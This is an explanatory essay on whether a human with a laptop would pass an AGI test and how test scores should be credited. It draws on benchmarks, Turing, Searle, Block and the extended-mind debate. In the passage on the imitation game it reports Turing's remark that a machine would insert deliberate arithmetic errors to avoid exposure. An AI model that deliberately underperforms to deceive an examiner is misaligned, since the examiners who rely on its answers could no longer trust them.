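# Would a Human with a Computer Pass an AGI Test, and What Would the Test Measure?

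## What is being asked when a person with a computer takes an AGI test?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad cognitive ability, and most people who propose tests for it use humans as the standard. Suppose an examiner gives one of these tests to an office clerk who has a laptop with a web browser, a spreadsheet and a calculator. The test includes some long multiplication, a list of digits to memorise, a puzzle game without instructions, and an afternoon of ordinary paperwork. The question is whether she passes if the examiner scores her answers by the same rule he would apply to an AI system.

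A person with a computer who passed an AGI test would not be an AGI, since she is not artificial. The question is whether the test's scoring rule would certify her performance if the examiner, like the judge in Alan Turing's imitation game, could see the answers but not who gave them. If it would not, the test seems flawed, because most people have a mind like hers in view when they talk about general intelligence. If it would, we still have to decide how much of the performance to credit to her, because the laptop did some of the work, such as the multiplication.

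### Check and yardstick

The test's designers can use the clerk's result in two ways. They can use it to check the test, because they already believe she is generally intelligent, and if she fails, they have reason to think the test demands more than general intelligence as we know it. Or they can use her score, whatever it is, as the level a machine must reach.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that players must work out for themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested about 500 members of the public before the launch. ARC Prize used this testing to check and calibrate the games' difficulty, and to count how many actions people need on each level. It now compares models with that count.

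The same result can mean different things in the two roles. If a typical person scores 40% on a test, that score is a warning when people serve as a check, but it is the target when they serve as the yardstick. A typical person cannot fail a test whose pass mark is the typical person's score. She can fail only if the mark is set in some other way, for instance by requiring every answer to be right.

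The laptop has opposite effects on the clerk's two roles. It helps her pass more often, which makes the test look less strict, but it also raises the score a machine has to match. An author could therefore make a test look fairer to people and tougher on machines by handing out laptops, without changing any questions.

### From Gubrud to the laptop

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper concerned with arms races. He defined advanced AGI as machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work in almost any part of industry or the military that now needs human intelligence. The machines need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in tasks such as running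 a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

In a less familiar passage of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud pointed out that a machine able to reason through a problem would also have immediate access to fast processors and databases of facts, and would never get tired. He concluded that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability. This bears directly on the clerk because Gubrud was comparing a machine with a built-in computer to a human brain without one.

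Hardly anyone noticed the paper. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, describes how the term was coined again. In 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with general abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list. The group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005 a stranger said in an online discussion that he had used the term in 1997, and people checked and found that he was right.

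Legg's circle wanted to pull the field back towards broad, humanlike machines after a decade of single-purpose systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Some of the goals for such machines were physical. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and the common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a human could do while sitting at a computer with an internet connection. On one common reading, the computer in the thought experiment is therefore part of what the term now means.

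Current definitions of AGI still measure machines against people, but they disagree about which people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions of AGI and related ideas going back to 1976. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar asked for one better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in 2023 on which "emerging" AGI roughly matches an unskilled human. The top level, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses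 a well-educated adult as its standard. ARC Prize instead compares learning, and defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Whether the clerk passes depends on which of these standards the examiner uses. She meets Chalmers's standard if she is about average, but no living person meets Suleyman and Bhaskar's.

These differences became hard to ignore in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and adds that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

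### The parts of a test

Five terms from the testing of AI systems come up constantly in arguments about the clerk.

A *benchmark*, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The coffee test is looser, a single pass-or-fail challenge, but people call both AGI tests.

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a specified group of people under specified conditions. For example, the baseline for each level of ARC-AGI-3 is the median number of actions among only the players who completed that level.

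A *pass mark* is the score at which a test's creators would say that a system has reached the human standard. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at 100% and gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage would take success on eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence. ARC Prize has no pass mark. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize said that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. A pass mark can also matter outside research. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025. Some of Microsoft's rights lasted until OpenAI declared AGI, and a panel of experts had to verify the declaration. How the panel would decide was an open question. Huxiu reports that Brockman has since said the term AGI no longer has any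 bearing on the agreement.

A *harness* is the software around an AI model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. At its maximum effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness and 98.6% in one that preserved its internal reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Whatever the examiner leaves on the clerk's desk is something like a harness for her.

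*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. Mitchell says that a machine that does well on a standardised exam, such as the bar exam, will not necessarily be able to do what a person with a similar score could do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who discuss the problem as external validity, also question whether benchmarks of "language understanding" measure language understanding.

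### Four test-takers

"A person with a computer" is too vague to support many conclusions, because "computer" could mean anything from a calculator to Astra. It helps to distinguish four test-takers.

1. The unaided person has no paper, calculator, computer or help from other people. If the test appears on a screen, the screen shows the questions and does nothing else.
2. The person with paper can write things down.
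3. The person with an ordinary computer has the usual software, such as a spreadsheet and a programming language, but no AI model. The examiner has to say whether she may use the internet, since a search might turn up the answers.
4. The person with an AI model has all of this and a current system such as Astra running on the computer.

Several abilities in the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues show how much depends on which tools the test-taker has. One is holding a short list of digits in mind and updating it. The unaided person has to remember the digits, but the person with paper can write them down, and then the item no longer tests her memory. In arithmetic, paper turns a very hard sum into a tedious one, and a spreadsheet makes it trivial. A spreadsheet is less help with an unfamiliar puzzle game, because the player has to work out the rules. The third test-taker could write a program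 to search for solutions, but only after she had understood how the game works. The fourth could leave the whole game to Astra.

Not everyone would use the model like that. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, says Astra only does faster what he could do himself. Moving from the third desk to the fourth therefore saves Goertzel time, but it may give a clerk who never learned calculus an ability she lacks.

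The same distinctions apply to machines. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model choose what notes to carry forward, which makes it roughly like the person with paper, except that a person also remembers the last few minutes without notes. The people behind the human baseline had no scratch pad. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could execute code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools. It seems reasonable to treat a score from the clerk and her spreadsheet the same way.

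### The argument and its disputed premises

Why should anyone care whether the clerk passes? The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. People are the agreed example of general intelligence.
2. A valid test of general intelligence should pass the agreed example.
3. So a test that people fail is too strict. (From 1 and 2.)
4. If people can do something only with a tool, the ability may belong to the tool.
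5. So a test that people pass only through their tools may be measuring the tools. (From 4.)

Together, 3 and 5 leave a test's author in an awkward position. If the unaided person fails, the author can lower the passing standard or allow tools, but allowing tools invites the complaint in 5.

Premise 1 has published support from Hendrycks and colleagues, who modelled their battery on human abilities because they regard humans as "the only existing example of general intelligence". But the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, accepts the concept but denies that humans qualify. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also objects to the word "people" because humans differ too much, in education and access to tools among other things, to form a single example.

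The dispute over premise 2 is partly about what an AGI test is for. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the premise, arguing that the average person, and arguably the majority of people, ought to qualify under any definition of general intelligence. One commenter disagrees, writing that most humans cannot do the things that make humanity's achievements interesting. The commenter adds that for years people used "AGI" for something powerful enough to be dangerous, so a definition that includes most humans no longer captures what the term meant. OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most valuable work, fits better with the commenter's view. An ordinary person ought to fail a test of that standard, and her failure would be no evidence that the test is too strict. Premise 2 therefore looks most secure for tests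 meant to detect general intelligence as such, and much weaker for tests of superior performance that are also called AGI tests.

Premise 4 is the one that is harder to defend when the person has a laptop. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues, in Musser's account, that language opens the way to ever broader abilities in AI models, partly because the models can call on other computational modules where they are weak. If that counts in a model's favour, it is hard to see why a clerk who knows when to open the spreadsheet should get no credit for it. The list of digits supports the opposite view, because she copied it down and read it back, so her perfect answer didn't measure her memory.

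## What does the computer add, and whose intelligence does a pass show?

Copying digits onto paper and using a spreadsheet both help the clerk, but people can easily overestimate what these tools let her do. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing wrote that a man with paper, a pencil, a rubber and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine.

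The term comes from Turing's earlier mathematics. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. For each situation, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the rule to use next. Mathematicians generally accept that for any calculation a person could do by following fixed instructions, there is a Turing machine that can do it too. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other by reading its table, so one device can do the work of all of them, which is why a laptop needs new software for a new job but no new wiring.

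The clerk can do the same with her pencil by looking up each step in a table of rules, writing the symbol and moving on. She needs the rubber because she sometimes has to replace a symbol, and the discipline because one improvised step can make every later step wrong. Turing called the combination of a person and written rules a "paper machine".

So she could calculate on paper anything that a laptop with ordinary software can, if she never ran out of paper or time and never made a slip.

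A laptop that nobody is using is a universal machine too, apart from its limited memory, but hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. Someone still has to find the right rules for a problem before the clerk or the laptop can follow them.

### A product of two ten-digit numbers

Suppose the test asks the clerk to multiply 4,817,263,905 by 7,390,582,146. The answer is 35,602,384,608,863,240,130.

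Using the school method, she multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which makes 100 small products, and then does about as many small additions. At three seconds a step, the 200 steps take ten minutes. If she gets each step right 99% of the time, her chance of a perfect answer is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. At 99.9%, it is about 82%. Checking her work can improve either figure but takes more time.

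In her head she would follow much the same steps, but she would also have to remember the partial results. Competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply eight-digit numbers without writing down any working, so a human brain can probably do the task, though most people usually could not.

In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an early computer he had designed, Turing said it would multiply two 32-digit binary numbers, nearly as large as the clerk's, in just over two milliseconds. That is about 300,000 times faster than her ten minutes on paper. The machine would do this with about 1,024 additions of ones and zeros, each of which a child could do. Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", a word that still meant people who calculated for a living.

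The clerk's laptop is far faster than the ACE, but she could still get this question wrong with it. Microsoft Excel keeps only 15 significant digits, so its answer would be 35,602,384,608,863,200,000. An examiner who wants the exact product has to mark that wrong. The programming language Python would give her every digit. If she has only the spreadsheet, she can split each number into two halves:

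(48,172 × 10⁵ + 63,905) × (73,905 × 10⁵ + 82,146)

Multiplying this out gives four products of ten digits each, which the spreadsheet can hold exactly. She then adds them on paper, shifting each to its proper place. A clerk who knows why this works gets full marks, while one with the same laptop who trusts the first number on the screen gets none.

Turing had noticed something similar about the human computers whom the ACE would replace. He said they can usually apply some common sense to judge how accurate an answer is, whereas users of a digital machine need proven limits on the error. If the clerk mistyped a digit at the front of one of the numbers, she could use common sense to catch the mistake. Since 4.8 billion times 7.4 billion is about 35.5 billion billion, she could see at once that an answer starting with 82 was wrong.

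### What Hassabis and LeCun concede

A public argument in December 2025 raised the question of whether abilities "in principle" should count. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves.

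Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, and he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. He also granted that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, because his memory and his time for each move are limited. But he argued that a general system with enough time, memory and data could in theory learn anything computable, and he called human brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines.

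LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained human brain with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning it can compute whatever a universal machine can. But he said it would be terribly inefficient for most problems, so it would do badly when time and memory are limited, as in chess.

Little of the factual dispute remains after these concessions. Hassabis accepts that real brains specialise, and LeCun accepts that an idealised person with paper can compute anything computable. They still disagree about which of these facts should determine what "general" means, and LeCun has further reasons for rejecting AGI as a concept.

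However, Turing's result does not establish Hassabis's claim that brains are general learners, because it concerns following rules rather than learning. The clerk could work through the rules for any calculation, but this does not show that she could discover those rules from examples. Hassabis did offer evidence about learning, pointing out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

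The concessions mean that much of the clerk's result depends on the examiner's conditions. With one minute for the ten-digit product, she fails on paper and passes with Python, but with an hour she may well pass with either. Chess is a more extreme case. With a modern chess program on the laptop, she could beat Carlsen by copying its moves, because the program supplies the search that LeCun said the brain lacks. Without it, she would lose to a decent club player, though she knows the same amount about chess either way.

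The result also depends on how strictly the test is marked. In the 1947 lecture Turing asked for "fair play" for machines when people test their intelligence. He said that we readily overlook a mathematician's blunders when he tries out a new technique, and give him another chance, but that a machine would probably get no mercy. He concluded that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. The clerk deserves the same fair play. A pass mark that requires every digit of every answer to be right would fail her, when she works on paper, for slips that people make all the time.

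### When the computer runs an AI model

So far the clerk has had to decide what to do with the software. Now suppose the examiner lets her run an AI model that passes the whole test by itself. She can type in each question, copy out each answer and get the model's score. She needs the same harness and enough time for the copying, but she doesn't need to understand the questions or the answers. A person with an AI model can therefore pass any test that the model can pass.

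She may not, though, because she may ask badly or overrule a correct answer. In an experiment that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, doctors diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. The model alone did better than the doctors who could consult it. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that the researchers had spent significant time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors, who had no training in prompting, wrote theirs in a few minutes. He credits the difference to the researchers, who wrote the better prompt.

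If Roitblat is right, part of a model's score is due to the person who wrote its prompt. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the prompt, and the doctors may also have ignored good advice. Under either explanation, having the software does not guarantee that a person will match its score.

The limiting case, in which the computer is allowed to run the model under test, also makes "better than a person with a computer" a peculiar standard. The model can then beat the person only if she uses it badly or runs out of time. This is a practical problem for anyone who collects human baselines, and it shows why the examiner needs to know whose ability the score measures.

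### Who is answering?

In most AGI tests, the examiner scores the answers and ignores how the test-taker produced them. The imitation game in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) works in a similar way. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room by teleprinter and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

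One of Turing's sample questions is the sum 34,957 plus 70,764. The answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. The mistake may well be deliberate, because Turing says elsewhere that a machine playing the game would introduce errors to avoid exposure. He also says that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

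Turing assumed that the people in his game had no calculating machine. A person with a laptop can do arithmetic quickly and correctly, so the interrogator can no longer take fast, correct sums as a sign of a machine, or slow, clumsy ones as the best a person could do.

The legal scholar Tim Wu imagined a test of an ordinary person with a smartphone in *If a Time Traveller Saw a Smartphone*, a 2014 essay for the New Yorker's website. In the scene, which The New Atlantis quotes, the woman is behind a curtain and a well-educated man from 1914 has to judge her intelligence. She recites any passage of Shakespeare or the Bible, solves difficult sums in seconds and speaks many languages with an odd accent. She describes almost any place on Earth as if she were looking down on it. When he asks how God can be both good and omnipotent, she gives him complex theoretical answers. Wu says the man would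 conclude that humans had become superintelligent.

In Rough Type's *The Reverse Turk*, Nicholas Carr calls the woman's memory a "parlor trick" and compares her with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human master hidden inside, though in Wu's scene the person is visible and the machine is hidden. According to a reader's comment under the post, Wu thought Carr was judging the human being, while another writer, Thompson, was judging the cyborg, meaning the human and the phone together. That seems right, and it means Carr and Thompson can agree on every fact about the woman and still disagree about how intelligent she is.

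The New Atlantis objects that the visitor's questions are suspiciously convenient. If he asked her to clarify her answer about God, or said that she had missed better passages in Aquinas, she might have nothing to say. If he told her that his son had died in the first months of the war, she would have to put down the phone and respond as a person. The essay adds that a machine could not do this.

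This was a good objection in 2014, and it still applies to a clerk with a search engine, who can find a paragraph on Aquinas much faster than she can learn to defend it. It applies less well to a clerk with an AI model, because current models can handle a follow-up question about Aquinas and write a decent letter of condolence. The visitor could not tell through the curtain whether there was any sympathy behind the letter. Follow-up questions used to separate what the clerk understood from what she had looked up, but they are much weaker evidence when the tool can answer them too.

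A commenter on the same essay compares Wu's conclusion to saying that people are faster than their ancestors because they have cars. Nobody thinks that a driver travelling at 100 kilometres an hour can run at that speed. But people use the word "intelligence" both for what a person can do alone and for what she can do with a computer, which makes the two easier to confuse.

### The Chinese room and the laptop

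The Frailest Thing's *Why A Life Made Easier By Technology May Not Necessarily Be Happier* suggests that Wu's scene may be closer to John Searle's Chinese room than to the Turing test. In 1948, Turing had described something very like the room at the end of *Intelligent Machinery*. He proposed an experiment with two rather poor chess players and an operator who works a paper machine for chess. One player sits in a separate room and plays either the other player or the paper machine. Turing thought this player might find it quite difficult to tell which. The operator follows the rules on the paper and need not be any good at chess.

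Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replaced chess with language. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't understand, and English rules for matching symbols by their shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he returns are answers. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands what he reads in English.

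Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because he can run the program and still understand no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, this implies that a programmed computer could appear to understand a language without understanding it, and that the Turing test is therefore inadequate.

The most important objection here is the "systems reply". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, this reply holds that the story directs attention to the wrong agent. On this view, the man in the room is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the system understands Chinese even though he does not. Judging Wu's cyborg instead of the human being follows the same reasoning.

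Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then have no parts outside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his head would now hold two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the man knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He accuses his opponents of assuming what they need to prove, since their only reason for saying the system understands is that it gives the right answers.

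How much of this applies to the clerk depends on what she does with the laptop. When she opens a spreadsheet to multiply two numbers, she knows what a product is, why she wants one and what to do with the result. Searle says that an adding machine understands nothing, and that people talk as though it did because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". He could say that the clerk understands the problem and the spreadsheet doesn't. If she pastes a Chinese question into an AI model and copies out the reply, she is much more like Searle in his room. A single test could contain both kinds of item, and a grader could not tell from the answer sheet which answers she understood.

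Banning the laptop would ensure that the person did the work, but not that she understood it. She may have memorised the rules, as Searle imagines the man in the room doing, and followed them as mechanically as the spreadsheet would have. Plenty of people learned long multiplication by rote and can get the right answer unaided, but could not explain why each row shifts one place to the left.

An examiner may also say that he never claimed to test for understanding. Many AGI definitions concern what a system can do, and Searle grants that his room produces perfect answers. His argument counts against an examiner who concludes from a system's right answers that it must have understood the questions.

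### A machine that looks everything up

Searle asked about understanding, while the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asked about intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason. He first tried to make the behavioural view as strong as possible. He pointed out that Turing's test depends on a judge, who may be too harsh on a machine with an odd style or too easily fooled. His example of people being fooled was Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

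Block therefore removed the judge and redefined conversational intelligence as the disposition to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He later replaced "disposition" with "capacity", since an intelligent being might be paralysed or unwilling to cooperate. The definition covers questions that nobody asks, so a system cannot satisfy it through luck or a lenient examiner.

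He then imagined a machine that satisfies it without thinking. Programmers write and store every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line. After the person's reply, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but Block says that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that what looks like its intelligence belongs to the programmers.

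Nobody could build Block's machine. If speakers had only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, 80 turns would produce 10⁸⁰ possible conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block needs the example only to be coherent, because he is using it to attack a definition of intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. That processing need not be human, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians because their minds worked differently from ours.

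Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but disputes the reason. He argues that its linguistic behaviour already shows this, because it says only what its programmers told it to say. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else is whispering to him.

If the test's questions and answers are on the web and the clerk may search for them, she has a small version of Block's machine. If an AI model supplies every line, she resembles the suitor. Block and Ben-Yami disagree about what an observer would be looking at, but an examiner could satisfy both by recording her screen. The recording would show whether she had worked out an answer or copied it, which the answer alone would not.

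Roitblat argues more generally that it is a fallacy to infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it, because a method that works only on that test can produce the same success as a general one. He discusses an old puzzle that shows the difference: if two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Someone with a laptop could write a program to try the arrangements one by one, while someone without a laptop might notice that every domino covers one square of each colour and that the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board.

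Both people correctly answer "no". To tell them apart, the examiner can ask about a much larger board. The colour argument gives the answer immediately, while a program that tries one arrangement after another will probably still be running when the test ends. New variations on a question can therefore reveal something about the method even if the examiner sees only the answers. But he cannot be certain, because the clerk might have found the colour argument online.

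### Could the laptop be part of her mind?

All this assumes that the clerk's mind ends at her skull and that the laptop is a tool she uses. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers rejected that assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, where he writes down everything important. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

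The parity principle in "The Extended Mind" holds that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it that were it inside the head. The paper uses the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together, to show that people already do some of this work outside their heads. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. So players press the button to find out whether a shape will fit.

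For Clark and Chalmers, an object counts as part of someone's mind only if the person relies on it much as Otto relies on his notebook. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that people do rely heavily on tools, but that this does not make the tools part of anyone's thinking. In later work they made the point with a joke, asking why the pencil thought that two plus two is four and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them.

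Clark answered that nobody should expect the pencil to think by itself. A single neuron does not think either, and it would be just as silly to say that a neuron saw a spiral because it was coupled to a monkey. The question is whether the part belongs to a larger system that thinks. On meaning, he pointed out that a person can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets only by convention. If conventional symbols can be part of thinking inside the head, Adams and Aizawa need another reason to exclude the ones in the notebook.

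Clark's reply answers the pencil joke, but it does not show that any particular tool belongs to the thinking system. To show that, we have to apply the conditions on Otto's notebook, which give different results for different laptops. The clerk is much like Otto if she has kept her records in the same spreadsheet for ten years and consults it without hesitation, but not if the examiner hands her an unfamiliar machine. A web page she has never seen before also fits the conditions poorly, because she has never accepted what it says and ought to check it.

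An AI model raises a different problem. If everything Astra does to solve a puzzle happened in the clerk's head, people would certainly call it thinking, so the parity principle alone would make the whole model part of her mind once she had the window open. Clark and Chalmers can appeal to their conditions about trust and availability to exclude the model, but a clerk who uses it all day and never doubts it may meet those too. They also do not object in principle to including other thinkers, and suggest that a regular waiter might hold some of a diner's beliefs about her favourite dishes. Even if all this is right, it shows only that there is a larger system to credit, not how much of that system's success is due to the clerk.

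### The person or the pair

An examiner who wants to know about the clerk has to find out what she adds to the laptop. He cannot work that out from a single score for the two together, so he could also test her without the laptop and see how far the laptop gets with nobody guiding it.

Even then he may not be able to divide the credit cleanly. Imagine that she scores 20% alone, the laptop scores nothing alone, and together they score 90%. She gets all 90 points if he credits her with what she adds to the laptop, but only 20 if he credits the laptop with the 70 it adds to her. The Shapley value, a standard compromise from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives her 55 points and the laptop 35. Now suppose the laptop runs an AI model that scores 95% alone, and the pair also scores 95%. Her share falls to 10 points and the laptop's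 rises to 85, although what she knows hasn't changed. The Shapley value is fair in a precise sense, but using it is still a choice about how to share the credit.

Testing the person alone does not remove other people's work from her score either. Turing compared a mathematician's long training to putting instruction tables into a machine, and added that no man adds very much to the body of knowledge. The clerk did not invent long multiplication. The case for crediting her with it anyway is that she can still use it tomorrow without a laptop. By that standard, she also deserves credit for knowing how to split the ten-digit numbers so that a spreadsheet can handle them, but none for the spreadsheet's speed and very little for an answer she copied from a model.

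If the examiner wants to test the person and computer together, most of these difficulties disappear. It doesn't matter which of them remembered the digits, and a pass is evidence that a person with this equipment can do the tasks, which is often what an employer wants to know. But the examiner then has to compare the person with a model that has similar tools, because a model without a calculator is a poor match for a clerk with a spreadsheet.

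The pair is also a less stable standard than a person alone. Premise 1 of the argument was that people are the agreed example of general intelligence, and people were presumably as intelligent in 1914 as they are now. But a clerk with a laptop might fail a test in the morning, install a new model and pass in the afternoon. If the test measures general intelligence and the unit is the pair, the examiner has to say that installing the model made the pair generally intelligent. He can say this without contradiction, but he would be using "general intelligence" to mean something that people can acquire by downloading software.

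## Which human sets the standard?

An examiner who tests the person without the laptop still has to choose which person to test. People often describe AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do on a computer, but no single human, including the clerk, can do everything that humans do on computers. A tax adviser, a film editor and a chip designer all work at computers, and none of them could do the others' jobs. A machine that fits the description therefore has to match different people on different tasks.

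"Human-level" could refer to at least four standards. A machine might have to match a typical person, a skilled worker in each field, the best person in each field, or all people working together. Papers that use the term do not always specify the standard, and the choice can make a pass mark several times higher or lower.

### Ten people and ten tasks

Suppose ten people take a test with ten tasks. Person 1 solves tasks 1 and 2, person 2 solves tasks 2 and 3, and so on up to person 10, who solves tasks 10 and 1. Each person scores 20%, but the panel score, meaning the share of tasks that at least one person solved, is 100%. It is still 100% if a task counts only when at least two people solved it, because every task has two solvers.

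If ten people each solve two tasks on a ten-task test, and together they solve all ten, the test's author can truthfully write that humans solve the whole test or that the average human solves a fifth of it. With a pass mark of 100%, a machine has to solve five times as many tasks as any of the ten people did. A machine that solves three tasks beats all of them but scores 70 points below the pass mark. The same choice between group and average performance arises with the 500 or so people who tried ARC-AGI-3.

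The pass mark is 20% if the standard is a typical person. It is 100% if the standard is a skilled worker in each field, because that standard excludes the eight people who could not do each task. Using the best person in each field also gives 100%, but the two standards differ once speed counts. If one solver takes ten minutes and the other takes twenty, a machine might need to finish in fifteen minutes to match the skilled workers and in ten to match the best. All the people together could set a higher standard, since two of them could share an eleventh task that neither could do alone.

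If everyone now gets a laptop that makes tasks 1 to 4 easy, individual scores rise to between 40% and 60%, while the panel score stays at 100%. The laptops bring the typical person closer to the panel, but no individual matches it.

A panel score is useful for showing that no task is broken or beyond human ability, but it doesn't describe any one person's performance.

### An average person, with or without training

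The LessWrong essay arguing that most humans should count as generally intelligent makes a similar complaint about "anything a human can do". It points out that Einstein could do many things that almost nobody else can, so a machine would need a genius's abilities to meet that standard. People then call AGI a human-level milestone and say it is far away because current models fall short of a threshold that almost no humans meet either.

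The essay, from 2025, proposes three terms:

- Strong AGI can do everything the average person can do on a computer.
- Weak AGI reasons at a human level but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory, perception or learning on the job.
- Baby AGI can solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if it is below average.

The author thought that baby AGI had clearly arrived by then, with either GPT-4 or one of the early models that reason at length before answering, and that weak AGI had almost arrived. A system as good as the smartest humans would be a weak form of superintelligence.

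One commenter wanted to keep "AGI" for something dangerous. The essay's author replied that the best-known warnings are about superintelligence, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the scenario *AI 2027*. This is a fair reading of those two works, but it doesn't show how everyone else had been using "AGI" for fifteen years.

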